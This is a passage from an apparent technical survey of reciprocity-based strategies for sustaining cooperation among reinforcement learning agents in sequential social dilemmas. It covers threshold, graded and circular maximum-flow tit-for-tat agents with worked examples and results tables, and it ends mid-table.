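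As an invented example, suppose the agent earns M = 0.10 points per step under mutual cooperation and E = 0.04 when exploited, and α is 0.25. Then T = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.085. The agent cooperates if it averages 0.09 and defects if it averages 0.08. Retaliation stops when the average climbs back above 0.085, so nobody has to calculate how long it should last.

The agent needs only its own rewards while it plays, though its designer still needs the partner's rewards to train the cooperative policy.

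### What it guarantees in the long run

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about very long games. The first is that if the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. A CCC agent may still retaliate by mistake after a run of bad luck, but defecting against a cooperator earns at least as much reward as cooperating, so the agent's average rises back above the threshold. Once the agent's surplus is large enough, bad luck is very unlikely ever to erase it, and from then on the agent only cooperates.

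That argument assumes that, against a cooperator, switching between the two policies never leaves the agent worse off than steady cooperation would. The assumption can fail if a policy takes many steps to carry out. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching stays in the middle and earns nothing. They propose using two thresholds, a lower one for starting to retaliate and a higher one for stopping. With the invented numbers, the agent might start defecting when its average falls to 0.085 and return to cooperation only when it reaches 0.094. Each new reward moves the average less as the game goes on, so the average takes longer to cross the gap and the agent stays with each policy for longer and longer stretches.

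The second result is that a partner who holds the agent's average reward below T earns no more in the long run than it would under mutual defection. If the average settles below T, the agent always defects from some point on. Because the selfish policies form an equilibrium, the partner can then do no better than to defect too.

A partner can still cheat a little, as long as it keeps the agent's reward just above the threshold. In the example, it can lower the agent's reward by almost 0.015 points per step, a quarter of the harm that full exploitation would do, without triggering permanent retaliation. The theorem therefore guarantees that cooperation is better for the partner than outright defection, but not that full cooperation is its best reply, which the theorem for amTFT does guarantee. A smaller α leaves less room for cheating but makes false alarms more common. CCC secures at least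 the mutual-defection reward against a partner pursuing its own long-run interest, but not against one willing to lose points to reduce the agent's.

Both results also depend on ergodicity, which here means that the long-run average reward from any given pair of policies is the same whatever state the game starts in. If players can permanently empty a lake of fish, even two perfect cooperators earn nothing after a collapse, and an agent with a threshold calculated for a full lake would treat its partner as a defector forever. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest a fix for one such case, in which a lasting but unknown condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor. The agent could judge by the inequality between the two rewards instead of by its own total, but it would then need to see the partner's rewards, which CCC was meant to do without.

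### Setting the threshold in a finite game

In a short game, an agent's average reward can easily fall below its long-run value even when its partner is cooperating. The agent may have started in a bad position or had bad luck, or the partner may have learned a slightly different way of cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore replace the fixed threshold T with one that changes at every step, and compare it with the agent's total reward instead of its average.

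The agent simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and a second between a cooperator and a defector. For each step, it takes a low quantile of the totals from the first batch, such as the 10th percentile, and the mean of the totals from the second. It then averages the two with weights 1 − α and α, as before.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that every reward is a single point and that points arrive independently at random.

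| Steps played | Mean total, both cooperate | Lowest tenth, both cooperate | Mean total, exploited | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 40 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 960 | 400 | 820 |

After 100 steps, the threshold is only 55% of what a cooperator expects to have, because luck still has a large effect. Even so, about 7% of agents with honest partners would fall below it, and about 21% of exploited agents would be above it. After 1,000 steps, fewer than 1% of agents with honest partners are below the threshold, and almost no exploited agents are above it. By 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.082 points per step, close to the long-run value of 0.085.

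### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in a game called Fishery, where two agents live on opposite shores of a lake. Each shore is a 5 × 5 grid, and an agent cannot leave its own shore or see the other. Fish appear at random, start young, and mature as they swim across to the other side. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish is worth 3. An agent that spares a young fish gives up 1 point so that its partner can earn 3. It cannot see whether its partner does the same, only how many mature fish arrive.

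The hidden shore made even the cooperative policy harder to learn. Methods that estimate the value of each position failed in Fishery. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect they failed because the agent sees much the same scene whether it eats a young fish or lets it swim away, although letting it go is worth more to the pair. They instead used plain policy gradient, which does not need those estimates, and trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme. Policies drawn at random from this pool then played 1,000-step games against opponents they had never trained with.

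| Strategy on Fishery | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Always defect | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

The first two rows imply that a defector earns 172 points against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 28. CCC's results are strong for an agent that never sees its partner. It earns 61 points against the same defector, only 3 less than another defector would, and CCC's partner earns 64 points more by cooperating than by defecting.

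Two CCC agents earn 125 points each, 16 less than two unconditional cooperators. The first guarantee does not cover this pairing, because it assumes a partner who always cooperates. When one CCC agent retaliates by mistake, fewer mature fish reach the other, which may then retaliate too. The illustrated Fishery threshold used an α of only 0.05. With that value and the averages for a full game, the threshold is 0.95 × 141 + 0.05 × 28 ≈ 135 points. A shortfall of about 4% would then trigger retaliation if the low quantile did not add some slack.

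IncentC leaves out partners who cheat only occasionally, so the score of 64 doesn't rule out a partner profiting from the loophole by eating a few young fish now and then.

### A long memory, and how to make amends

Because the agent averages its rewards over the whole game, a partner that has cooperated for a long time can defect for a while before the agent retaliates. With the same invented rates and the long-run threshold of 0.085, the agent has 100 points after 1,000 steps of mutual cooperation, 15 more than it needs. If the partner then starts defecting, that surplus shrinks by 0.045 points per step, so the agent keeps cooperating for another 333 steps. In general, this delay lasts α/(1 − α) times as long as the earlier cooperation. With α = 0.05, it would be about 53 steps. CCC therefore retaliates more slowly the longer its partner has cooperated, though Axelrod's tournaments suggested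 that slow retaliation is a mistake.

The agent is also slow to resume cooperating. Suppose both players have defected for 1,000 steps, earning 0.05 points each per step, and the partner then returns to cooperation. The agent has 50 points and needs 85 to cooperate. If it earns 0.13 points per step by exploiting the partner, it gains on the threshold by 0.045 per step, so the partner has to cooperate for about 780 steps before the agent does.

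The partner can shorten the wait by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". An extra 0.05 points per step would cut the 780 steps to about 370. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the partner could let the agent score, so that the agent gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. AmTFT has no equivalent, because it retaliates for the number of steps it has calculated, regardless of gifts. But it is hard for a partner to work out that gifts help from watching the agent defect.

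### Rare, large losses in Pong

CCC also works in games where the agent can see everything, so its results there can be compared with amTFT's. Peysakhovich and Lerer found CCC just as effective in Coins on a larger 8 × 8 board. In Pong, they compared the two agents in both the ordinary dilemma and the risky version, where each goal carries a one-in-ten chance of a 20-point loss.

| Game and strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
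|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong, CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong, amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC is slightly ahead on all three scores, although its leads on Safety and IncentC are smaller than the 2 points lost on a single goal. In the risky game, a partner earns 5.7 points more by defecting against CCC than by cooperating with it, so the rule no longer gives the partner a reason to cooperate.

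This happens because the first loss usually comes late in risky Pong. The scores for unconditional cooperation in ordinary Pong imply that a defector scores about 12 goals per game against a cooperator. In ordinary Pong, the cooperator loses 2 points at the first of those goals, but in risky Pong its first loss comes, on average, at the tenth, when the game is nearly over. The chance that 12 goals bring no loss is 0.9¹², or 28%, and in those games the agent can't tell from its rewards that its partner is defecting. CCC still gives away about half as much as unconditional cooperation, which has a Safety of −23.6 in this game.

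The games lasted 1,000 steps, but CCC's guarantees hold only as game length approaches infinity. In a game ten times as long, a defector would score about 120 goals and cause about 12 losses, which would be hard to mistake for bad luck. CCC needs longer games when rewards are more random or when the starting position matters for longer.

Although AmTFT has advantages in the risky game, two copies of it lose 3.6 points each, while two CCC agents lose almost nothing. Cooperators rarely score, so CCC agents have few losses to misread.

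### Judging outcomes and judging actions

Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT an intention-based strategy because it responds to an action's expected consequences before they occur. CCC reacts more slowly but needs less computation. It used 32 simulated games of each kind, each advancing one step for every step of the real game. A designer could calculate the thresholds once and reuse them.

If a partner gives up some of its own reward to harm the agent, amTFT also records no debit, but CCC retaliates because the agent's rewards fall. However, CCC will also punish a cooperating partner when a shortage of fish lowers those rewards.

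Which methods a designer can use depends mostly on what the agent can see. In Fishery, amTFT could not run because the partner's actions are hidden. Later work studies agents that lack other information. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* describes an agent that learns from its own rewards alone but sees the whole state and its partner's actions. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) study nearly the reverse of Fishery's setting, with agents that see what the others do but not what they earn. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from their situations. In two of three games these agents did as well as agents given the true rewards, but in most of the experiments the same events were rewarding for everyone, which makes the others' rewards much easier to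 guess.

People respond to both a partner's choice and its result. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by rolling one of three dice, weighted towards a selfish, a fair or a generous split. A second player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the first player's payoff. Choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost the first player $1.47 on average, while a selfish result instead of a fair one cost $4.29, whichever die had produced it. Of the 30 people who responded, 11 went by the result alone, 14 by both the result and the choice of die, and none by the choice alone. The other five gave the same response every time.

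Peysakhovich and Lerer cite this experiment as evidence that people rely on outcomes more than an optimal player would. But the players met only once, so the second player had no future cooperation to protect. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) studied repeated games in which chance sometimes changed a player's move but the partner could see the intended move. Most people responded only to intentions, and they cooperated about as much as people do in games without these random changes. When cooperation was especially profitable, some players also considered outcomes, forgiving an attempted defection if chance had turned it into cooperation.

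## Matching degrees of cooperation with a learned detector

AmTFT and CCC both switch between full cooperation and full defection. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) designed an agent that can also cooperate partially. It estimates how cooperative its partner is on a scale from 0 to 1, then cooperates slightly more than that. A neural network makes the estimate from recent screen images, so during play the agent doesn't need to know the partner's actions or rewards.

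Wang and colleagues call their games sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their test for such games is much like the one Leibo and colleagues applied to Gathering, except that the long-run rewards from at least one starting state must form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues' sequential social dilemmas also include versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt.

### Policies between cooperation and defection

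Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues train only a cooperative policy and a defecting one. They mix the two to get the rest:

π_w = w × π_c + (1 − w) × π_d

Here π_c and π_d are the action probabilities of the cooperative and defecting policies, and w is the cooperation degree. In an invented example, the cooperative policy fires a beam with probability 0.02 in a given position, and the defecting policy fires with probability 0.30. At a cooperation degree of 0.5, the agent fires with probability 0.16.

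The degrees only rank policies, and a policy of degree 0.6 is not twice as cooperative as one of degree 0.3. In Gathering, for instance, removing a player takes two hits, so if an agent halves its chance of hitting at each opportunity, the chance of two hits in a row falls to a quarter of its previous value.

Mixing works like tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy acts. This suits a choice such as whether to fire, but it can fail when the two policies head for different places. An agent of degree 0.5 may go back and forth between them, like the agent in Peysakhovich and Lerer's example that gets stuck in the middle of a room. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) also uses degrees of cooperation, but its agents toss the coin only at fixed intervals and follow the chosen policy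 until the next toss.

### Training the detector

The detector takes a sequence of recent screen images as input. Three convolutional layers extract visual patterns from each image, and two LSTM layers of 256 units combine this information across the sequence. A single output then gives the probability that the partner is following its cooperative policy. The convolutional layers also feed an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the original image. Wang and colleagues train the detector and autoencoder together because reconstruction helps the shared layers learn useful features and makes training faster and steadier.

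The training examples come from recorded games in which the judged player follows one of its two trained policies, while the other player uses policies with various degrees of cooperation. Each sequence has the label 1 if the judged player was cooperating and 0 if it was defecting. No examples have intermediate labels.

In the Apple-Pear game, described below, the training loss gives mistakes about defectors twice the weight of mistakes about cooperators, which lowers the detector's estimates of cooperation. If the chance of cooperation given the evidence is q, the output that minimises the loss is q/(q + 2(1 − q)), which is 1/3 when q is 1/2 and about 0.82 when q is 0.9.

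A probability of cooperation is also different from a degree of cooperation. Given a long enough sequence, an ideal classifier could become almost certain that a partner of degree 0.5 resembles one trained policy more than the other, and its output would then approach 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. The network's output therefore needs to be tested before it is used as a degree.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on partners with eleven degrees of cooperation, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its average output ranked the partners correctly and rose almost in a straight line with their true degree. The paper shows these results in graphs but gives no error rate, and an average can be accurate even if single readings vary a lot. The output also depended on how the agent was playing, so the researchers fitted a separate line for each of the agent's own degrees and used the line for the nearest degree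 to convert the output into an estimate.

They tested only mixtures of the two policies that had supplied the training examples. In *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a workshop version of the work, Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that the detector should also handle unfamiliar policies because it learns general signs of defection, such as frequent firing. That is plausible for a partner who fires a lot, but an unfamiliar policy could defect in a way that looks quite different.

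### Setting the agent's own degree

A single reading may be wrong, so the agent smooths its readings before responding:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × detected degree

own degree = new estimate + bonus

The smoothing factor η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest reading gets. The bonus, which Wang and colleagues call the reciprocation level, is meant to encourage the partner to cooperate more. They say it can be quite low but give no value. The agent's degree of cooperation cannot exceed 1.

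Suppose η is 0.5, the bonus is 0.1 and the old estimate is 0.8. The partner defects for two rounds and then returns to its earlier behaviour.

| Round | Detected degree | New estimate | Agent's own degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The agent lowers and restores its cooperation in stages. If the partner kept defecting, the agent's degree of cooperation would fall towards 0.1, so the bonus also sets how much the agent continues to cooperate with a committed defector.

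The bonus lets two copies that start by defecting reach full cooperation. Each copy plays 0.1 above its estimate of the other's cooperation, so both estimates rise by η × 0.1 = 0.05 per round until the pair cooperates fully. Without the bonus, each would correctly estimate that the other was defecting, and both would defect forever.

A small bonus is enough only if the detector is accurate, so the fitted lines that correct its output matter a great deal. If the detector reads every degree 10% too low, two copies stop climbing at the degree x where x = 0.9x + bonus, so x is ten times the bonus. A bonus of 0.05 would leave them at 0.5, and only a bonus of at least 0.1 would bring them to full cooperation.

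### A selfish partner's best reply

In the continuous donation game, which *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* describes, a player who cooperates to degree λ pays λc to give the other player λb, where b is greater than c. If a partner raises its degree for one round, the smoothed rule returns the favour gradually over later rounds. With a discount factor γ, the share returned is worth

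ηγ/(1 − γ(1 − η)),

and cooperating pays only if this share exceeds c/b. With no smoothing (η = 1), the share is simply γ. With η = 0.02, the value Wang and colleagues used in one of their games, it is about 0.66 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.15 at γ = 0.9. Smoothing protects the agent from false readings, but it also means that only a patient partner has a reason to cooperate.

The bonus also creates a loophole. With a bonus of 0.1, a partner that cooperates to degree 0.9 already gets full cooperation in return, so it has no reason to cooperate more. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar weakness in a population of players. A generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against its own type, but uncooperative strategies can always invade.

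### Apple-Pear and Fruit Gathering

Wang and colleagues tested the agent in two games. In Apple-Pear, a blue player prefers the single red apple on the board and a red player prefers the single green pear. A player earns 1 point for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 for each move. Before deductions for moves, the two players earn a total of 2 points if each takes its preferred fruit, but 1.5 if one takes both.

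For this game, the researchers trained one controller to move both players and maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. Equal weights produced the cooperative policies. For the defecting policies, a player's own reward had a weight of 0.75 and the other's 0.25. At those weights, taking the other player's fruit adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to the controller's weighted sum, more than the 0.25 it gives up. The researchers avoided a weight of zero because a player with that weight would learn to avoid fruit altogether, which would also distort what the other player learned.

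The second game, Fruit Gathering, is a version of Leibo and colleagues' Gathering. Apples grow back after 40 frames, and a player hit twice is removed for 20 frames. Both players value apples equally, so a single controller with unequal weights might let one player collect all the apples. The researchers therefore trained the players separately, each on its own reward plus a share of the other's. The share was 0 for the defecting policy and 0.5 for the cooperative one.

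They then played policies of all eleven degrees against each other. Wang and colleagues give the lowest and highest average rewards:

| Game | First player | Second player | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear | 0.67 to 0.92 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 1.49 to 1.74 |
| Fruit Gathering | 35.5 to 118.1 | 36.3 to 118.2 | 151.1 to 157.0 |

The total rose as both players became more cooperative, but each player gained if it alone became less cooperative. Cooperation raises the total much more in Apple-Pear, where the highest total is 17% above the lowest, than in Fruit Gathering, where the difference is only 4%. A defector in Fruit Gathering mostly takes apples that its rival would have collected, so the total hardly changes.

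We can use these ranges to estimate roughly how patient a partner must be. Suppose the highest and lowest totals come from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the individual extremes come from one player exploiting the other. In Fruit Gathering, R is then about 78.5, T about 118 and S about 36. If a whole game counts as one round of tit-for-tat, the threshold (T − R)/(R − S) is about 0.93, much higher than the 2/3 for the usual payoffs. In Apple-Pear it is about 0.37. Reciprocity should therefore be much harder to sustain in Fruit Gathering than in Apple-Pear against a partner that pursues its own reward.

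### Results against copies and changing partners

Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation in both games from all four combinations of starting policies, even the hardest, where both began by defecting. In Apple-Pear this took only a few episodes. Wang and colleagues explain that a player close to its preferred fruit will collect it whether it is cooperating or defecting, so a defector often looks cooperative and its partner responds by cooperating more. A real defector would presumably also benefit from being mistaken for a cooperator.

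Fruit Gathering took longer. The detector relies mainly on how often a player fires, and each player keeps defecting while the other keeps firing. The smoothing factor η also differed. It was 1 in Apple-Pear, so the agent responded fully to each new reading. In Fruit Gathering it was 0.02, and at that setting an estimate takes 34 steps to move halfway to a new value and 114 to move nine-tenths of the way.

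The researchers tested the agent with a partner that alternated between cooperating and defecting, switching every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. They did not report separate tests against permanent cooperators and permanent defectors. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have against the same partner, and the two players' total reward was higher than when the agent always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner might have switched again by the time the agent had adjusted. In Fruit Gathering, the detector's input covered 50 screens, so for a while after each switch it still included the partner's old behaviour.

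These results show that the agent can follow a partner's changes, but not that its rule gives a partner a reason to cooperate. The partner changed on a fixed schedule, so retaliation could not influence it, and a selfish agent would have done best by always defecting. Wang and colleagues did not measure IncentC or train a selfish learner against the agent, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with amTFT.

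### What graded responses gain and lose

A graded response limits the damage from small errors. If the detector scores a full cooperator at 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 cancels the error, and if the score is 0.8, the agent cooperates only slightly less. With a binary switch, an error that crosses the threshold triggers full retaliation. A graded agent also responds to minor cheating that a binary agent would ignore until it added up.

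The drawback is that a partner can more easily miss a small retaliation. With the invented firing probabilities from above, an agent that lowers its degree from 0.9 to 0.8 raises its chance of firing from 4.8% to 7.6% per step. Over 50 steps, the average rises from 2.4 shots to 3.8, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. A switch from full cooperation to full defection would raise the average from 1 shot to 15, which is hard to miss. A partner that learns from experience may therefore need many more games to discover that its small thefts caused the agent's small retaliation.

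### A later detector that needs no labels

Later researchers have reused parts of this approach, but direct retests of the whole method are hard to find. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent, which also learns to detect defection and scales its response to the severity. Its detector learns which of the partner's possible actions would most reduce the agent's immediate reward and gives those actions a higher probability, without needing examples labelled as cooperation or defection. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

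The agent fines its partner more for actions the detector rates as more harmful. It fines less often if earlier fines have failed to reduce defection, because each fine also reduces its own reward. In Coins, a full fine takes 1.1 points from the partner, slightly more than the 1 point the partner gains by stealing a coin.

When Tang and colleagues removed the detector, the players' total reward, excluding fines and their costs, fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in Coins and from 439 to 61 in a foraging game with 12 agents. Graded punishment in these games depended heavily on a working detector. The fines also avoid much of the clarity problem because they reduce the partner's reward immediately, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent can retaliate only through the way it plays.

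## Four deep Q-network agents that can only help each other in a circle

The agents described so far face one partner, so their retaliation falls on the partner who defected. In a larger group, an agent may have no way to reward or punish the player who helps it. For example, A may be able to help only B, B only C, and C only A. Le Gléau and colleagues designed a hybrid agent for groups like this by replacing amTFT's two-player switch with a rule that searches for circles of help.

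### Circular social dilemmas

Le Gléau and colleagues call such a game a circular social dilemma. At least three players form a ring, and each can help the next player but not the previous one. A player earns more when the previous player helps it and less when it helps the next one. For at least some levels of cooperation, the recipient must also gain more than the giver loses, or helping would not benefit the group as a whole.

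The motivating example is a group of agents that share goods such as electricity. The first item of a kind is worth 4 to its owner, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. An agent with four items of one kind loses 1 by giving one away, and a recipient with none gains 4. The recipient may have spare goods that a third agent lacks but none that the giver lacks. If enough agents give away their surplus, the help eventually comes back to the first giver.

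### The Collect game

Le Gléau and colleagues tested their agent in Collect, a grid world they built with four agents, each with its own colour and confined to its own room. Coins of various colours appear in the rooms. When an agent collects a coin, the agent of that coin's colour gets 2 points. If the coin is another agent's colour, the collector loses 1 point.

Taking another player's coin harms that player in Coins but helps them in Collect. A defector in Collect leaves the other agents' coins where they are. Uncollected coins eventually disappear, but they always last long enough for an agent to walk from one corner of the room to the opposite one. A new coin replaces each one that disappears or is collected, so the number in each room stays the same.

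A 4 × 4 matrix sets the probability that a new coin in one agent's room has another agent's colour, which determines who can help whom. In the circular game, agent 1's room contains only agent 2's coins, agent 2's room only agent 3's, agent 3's room only agent 4's, and agent 4's room only agent 1's. Another matrix divides the agents into two pairs who can help each other directly, and a third makes every colour equally likely in every room. The designer can also change the matrix during a game.

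### Why ordinary tit-for-tat stops the circle

Suppose each agent in the circular game can collect one coin per round. If all four do so, each loses 1 point and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If only agent 1 stops, it still receives 2 points but loses none. Agent 2 then earns −1, and the other two still earn 1 each. If everyone stops, everyone earns 0. These payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1) satisfy the inequalities for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no agent is helped by the agent it helps.

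Under ordinary tit-for-tat, agent 1 helps agent 2 in the first round. Agent 2 can't return the help because its room has no coins of agent 1's colour, but agent 1 counts this as a defection and stops helping. The other three agents do the same, so all help ends after one round, although no agent has cheated. Agent 1 can't reward agent 4, which did help it, because agent 1's room has no coins of agent 4's colour.

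Treating the other three agents as a single opponent would avoid this mistake, but then an agent could not tell which of them was the free rider.

Agents could instead pass on whatever they receive, so that each helps the next player if the previous player has just helped it. Biologists call this upstream reciprocity. It keeps help moving around the circle, but a defector loses nothing until its defection has travelled all the way round. If agent 1 stops helping in round 1, agent 2 stops in round 2, agent 3 in round 3 and agent 4 in round 4. Agent 1 therefore saves 1 point in round 1 and loses 2 points in round 4. With a discount factor γ, it has a reason to cooperate only if 2γ³ ≥ 1, or 2γᴷ⁻¹ ≥ 1 in a circle of K players.

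| Players in the circle | Rounds before the loss | Lowest γ that deters defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.93 |

Agents in a longer circle have to be more patient. Le Gléau and colleagues' agent can avoid most of the delay in responding to a defection because it observes everyone's conduct. Agent 4 can therefore respond to agent 1's defection in the next round, before suffering any loss itself.

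### Policies for choosing whom to help

The agent needs policies that help particular players, so its designer trains each policy on a sum of everyone's rewards, weighted by a vector of ones and zeros. For agent 1, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) counts only its own reward. Collecting agent 2's coin is then worth −1, so agent 1 learns to leave it alone. With the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), agent 2's reward of 2 also counts, so the same coin is worth −1 + 2 = 1 and agent 1 learns to collect it.

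The network is a small DQN with two hidden layers of 150 and 100 units. Its input is a stack of eight grids covering only the agent's own room. Four grids mark the agents' positions, and four mark the coins, with one grid per colour. The agent can move in any of the four directions or stand still.

In principle, an agent needs one policy for every possible vector. That is 2ᴺ policies with N agents, or 16 with four agents and 1,024 with ten. Le Gléau and colleagues avoided most of the training by reusing one cooperative policy for all the agents. A program reorders the grids before they reach the network, so that the player being helped always appears in the same position. This works in Collect because helping a different player changes only the colour of the coins.

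The reciprocity rule produces degrees of cooperation between 0 and 1, but each trained policy either cooperates with a given player or doesn't. Every five steps, the agent therefore chooses at random whether to cooperate with each of the other players, using its degree of cooperation with that player as the probability, and follows the policy that matches those choices. If its degree of cooperation with agent 2 is 0.6, it collects agent 2's coins in about 60% of these five-step periods. Unconditional cooperators in Collect gather about one coin every six steps, so each choice lasts roughly as long as it takes to collect one coin.

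### Tit-for-tat with inertia and forgiveness

To set these degrees, the agent uses a continuous version of tit-for-tat. The formula combines earlier proposals with a random element that Le Gléau and colleagues added. With the settings they used in Collect, it is

own degree = 0.6 × own last degree + 0.4 × [g + (1 − g) × other's last degree].

The weight of 0.6 gives the agent inertia, so it moves only part of the way towards its target at each step. The generosity bonus, g, starts at 0.3. With that bonus, if the other player cooperated to degree 0.5, the target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

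A constant bonus has the same weakness as the one in Wang and colleagues' agent, because a player who never cooperates still receives some help. The second version of the rule therefore adjusts g at each step:

new g = g + 0.6 × (other's last degree − own last degree),

with a minimum of zero. Generosity grows if the other player gives more than the agent does, and shrinks if it gives less. Here is what happens when an agent has been cooperating fully and its partner stops for good:

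| Steps since the partner stopped | Constant g | Adaptive g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Long run | 0.30 | 0 |

The adaptive version cuts off a defector completely, but it can also trap two honest agents in defection. If both have stopped cooperating and both have a g of zero, neither gives more than the other, so g stays at zero and they defect forever. The third version adds 0.3 to g with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the other player has done. One such addition can restart cooperation. The agent gives a little, so its partner receives more than it gave. The partner's g then rises by as much as the first agent's falls, which preserves their combined g while both agents become more cooperative.

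A committed defector gains fairly little from this forgiveness. After a single addition of 0.3, the agent gives it slightly less than one step's worth of full help before g returns to zero. Additions occur once every ten steps on average, so the defector receives at most about a tenth of what an unconditional cooperator would give it.

*Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a companion paper by Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, studies the rule without any learned policies. It proves two results about the version without random forgiveness. The first is that if everybody in a circle uses the rule, all the degrees of cooperation approach 1. With an inertia of 0.6 and a starting g of 0.3, the distance to full cooperation shrinks by 12% at each step, whatever the size of the circle, so players that start at zero reach 0.54 after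 6 steps and about 0.9 after 18. The second is that help to a constant defector falls to zero if g adapts fast enough.

The agents start at zero, so unlike Axelrod's tit-for-tat, they do not open by cooperating. They rely on their initial generosity to get started.

### Finding a circle with maximum flow

Continuous tit-for-tat on its own would still fail in the circular game, because agent 2 never gives agent 1 anything to respond to. Le Gléau and colleagues solve this by modeling help as a flow through a network. Each arrow in the network runs from a player to another player it can help, and has a capacity between 0 and 1.

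At each step, the agent first uses the continuous tit-for-tat formula to set two limits. It limits its help to each possible recipient based on how much that recipient has been giving to anyone, and its total help based on how much it has been receiving from anyone. In the circular game, agent 1 keeps helping agent 2 as long as agent 2 helps agent 3 and agent 4 helps agent 1.

The agent then looks for the largest amount of help that can leave it, pass through other players and return. Maximum-flow algorithms solve this kind of problem, but they normally need a source and a separate destination. The agent therefore represents itself as two points, a source where all its outgoing arrows start and a destination where all its incoming arrows end. The flow along each outgoing arrow becomes the agent's new degree of cooperation with the player it points to. Because the flow must return, the agent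 gives nothing to a player if no chain of help leads from that player back to the agent.

An example in the companion paper shows how this can reduce help to an uncooperative player without ending cooperation. Four players form a circle in which each can help the next with a capacity of 1, and weaker arrows with a capacity of 0.5 allow help to skip a player. One player has been cooperating only to degree 0.6. The maximum flow sends 0.6 through that player and 0.4 past it, so the full amount still returns to the agent and only the uncooperative player receives less.

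If agent 1 stops helping in a pure circle, agent 4 reduces its help to agent 1, and agent 2, which no longer receives help, reduces its help to agent 3. One step later, agent 3 observes that agent 4 is giving less and cuts back too, although agent 4 was only responding to agent 1. These agents cannot distinguish justified retaliation from defection. Their confusion does little additional harm in a pure circle, because the other agents cannot form a circle without agent 1.

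Several equally large flows may exist, and the choice between them affects the group. The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, a standard method, favours short circles, while min-cost flow can favour long ones that include more players. Le Gléau and colleagues compared the two in the companion paper, using games with three, four and six players in which each player can help the next two.

With six players, ordinary tit-for-tat failed completely because no two players could help each other directly. With four, players on opposite sides of the circle could pair up, so tit-for-tat reached a partial solution. With three, every pair could cooperate directly, and tit-for-tat came close to the best result. Long circles worked best overall, both for encouraging cooperation and protecting the agents from defectors.

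Both graph methods had trouble when several circles were equally good. Three players who can all help each other can pass help around in either direction, but if they choose different directions, the help does not come back as they expect. The exchangeability assumption behind amTFT rules out this kind of problem, but Le Gléau and colleagues leave it unsolved for their agent.

### Results in the circle and in pairs

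In Collect, Le Gléau and colleagues compared the graph agent with three others: a selfish DQN, an agent with the same learned policies but ordinary tit-for-tat between pairs, and an unconditional cooperator. The incentive score is IncentC for one agent facing three users of the strategy being tested, and the safety score is Safety for one user facing three defectors. Welfare is the four agents' total reward per step when all use the strategy. The table gives averages over five 500-step games, multiplied by 100, so a score of 1 equals 5 points over a whole game.

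| Agent | Circle: welfare | Circle: incentive | Circle: safety | Pairs: welfare | Pairs: incentive | Pairs: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish DQN | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −15.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 | 64.1 | 12.5 | −1.6 |
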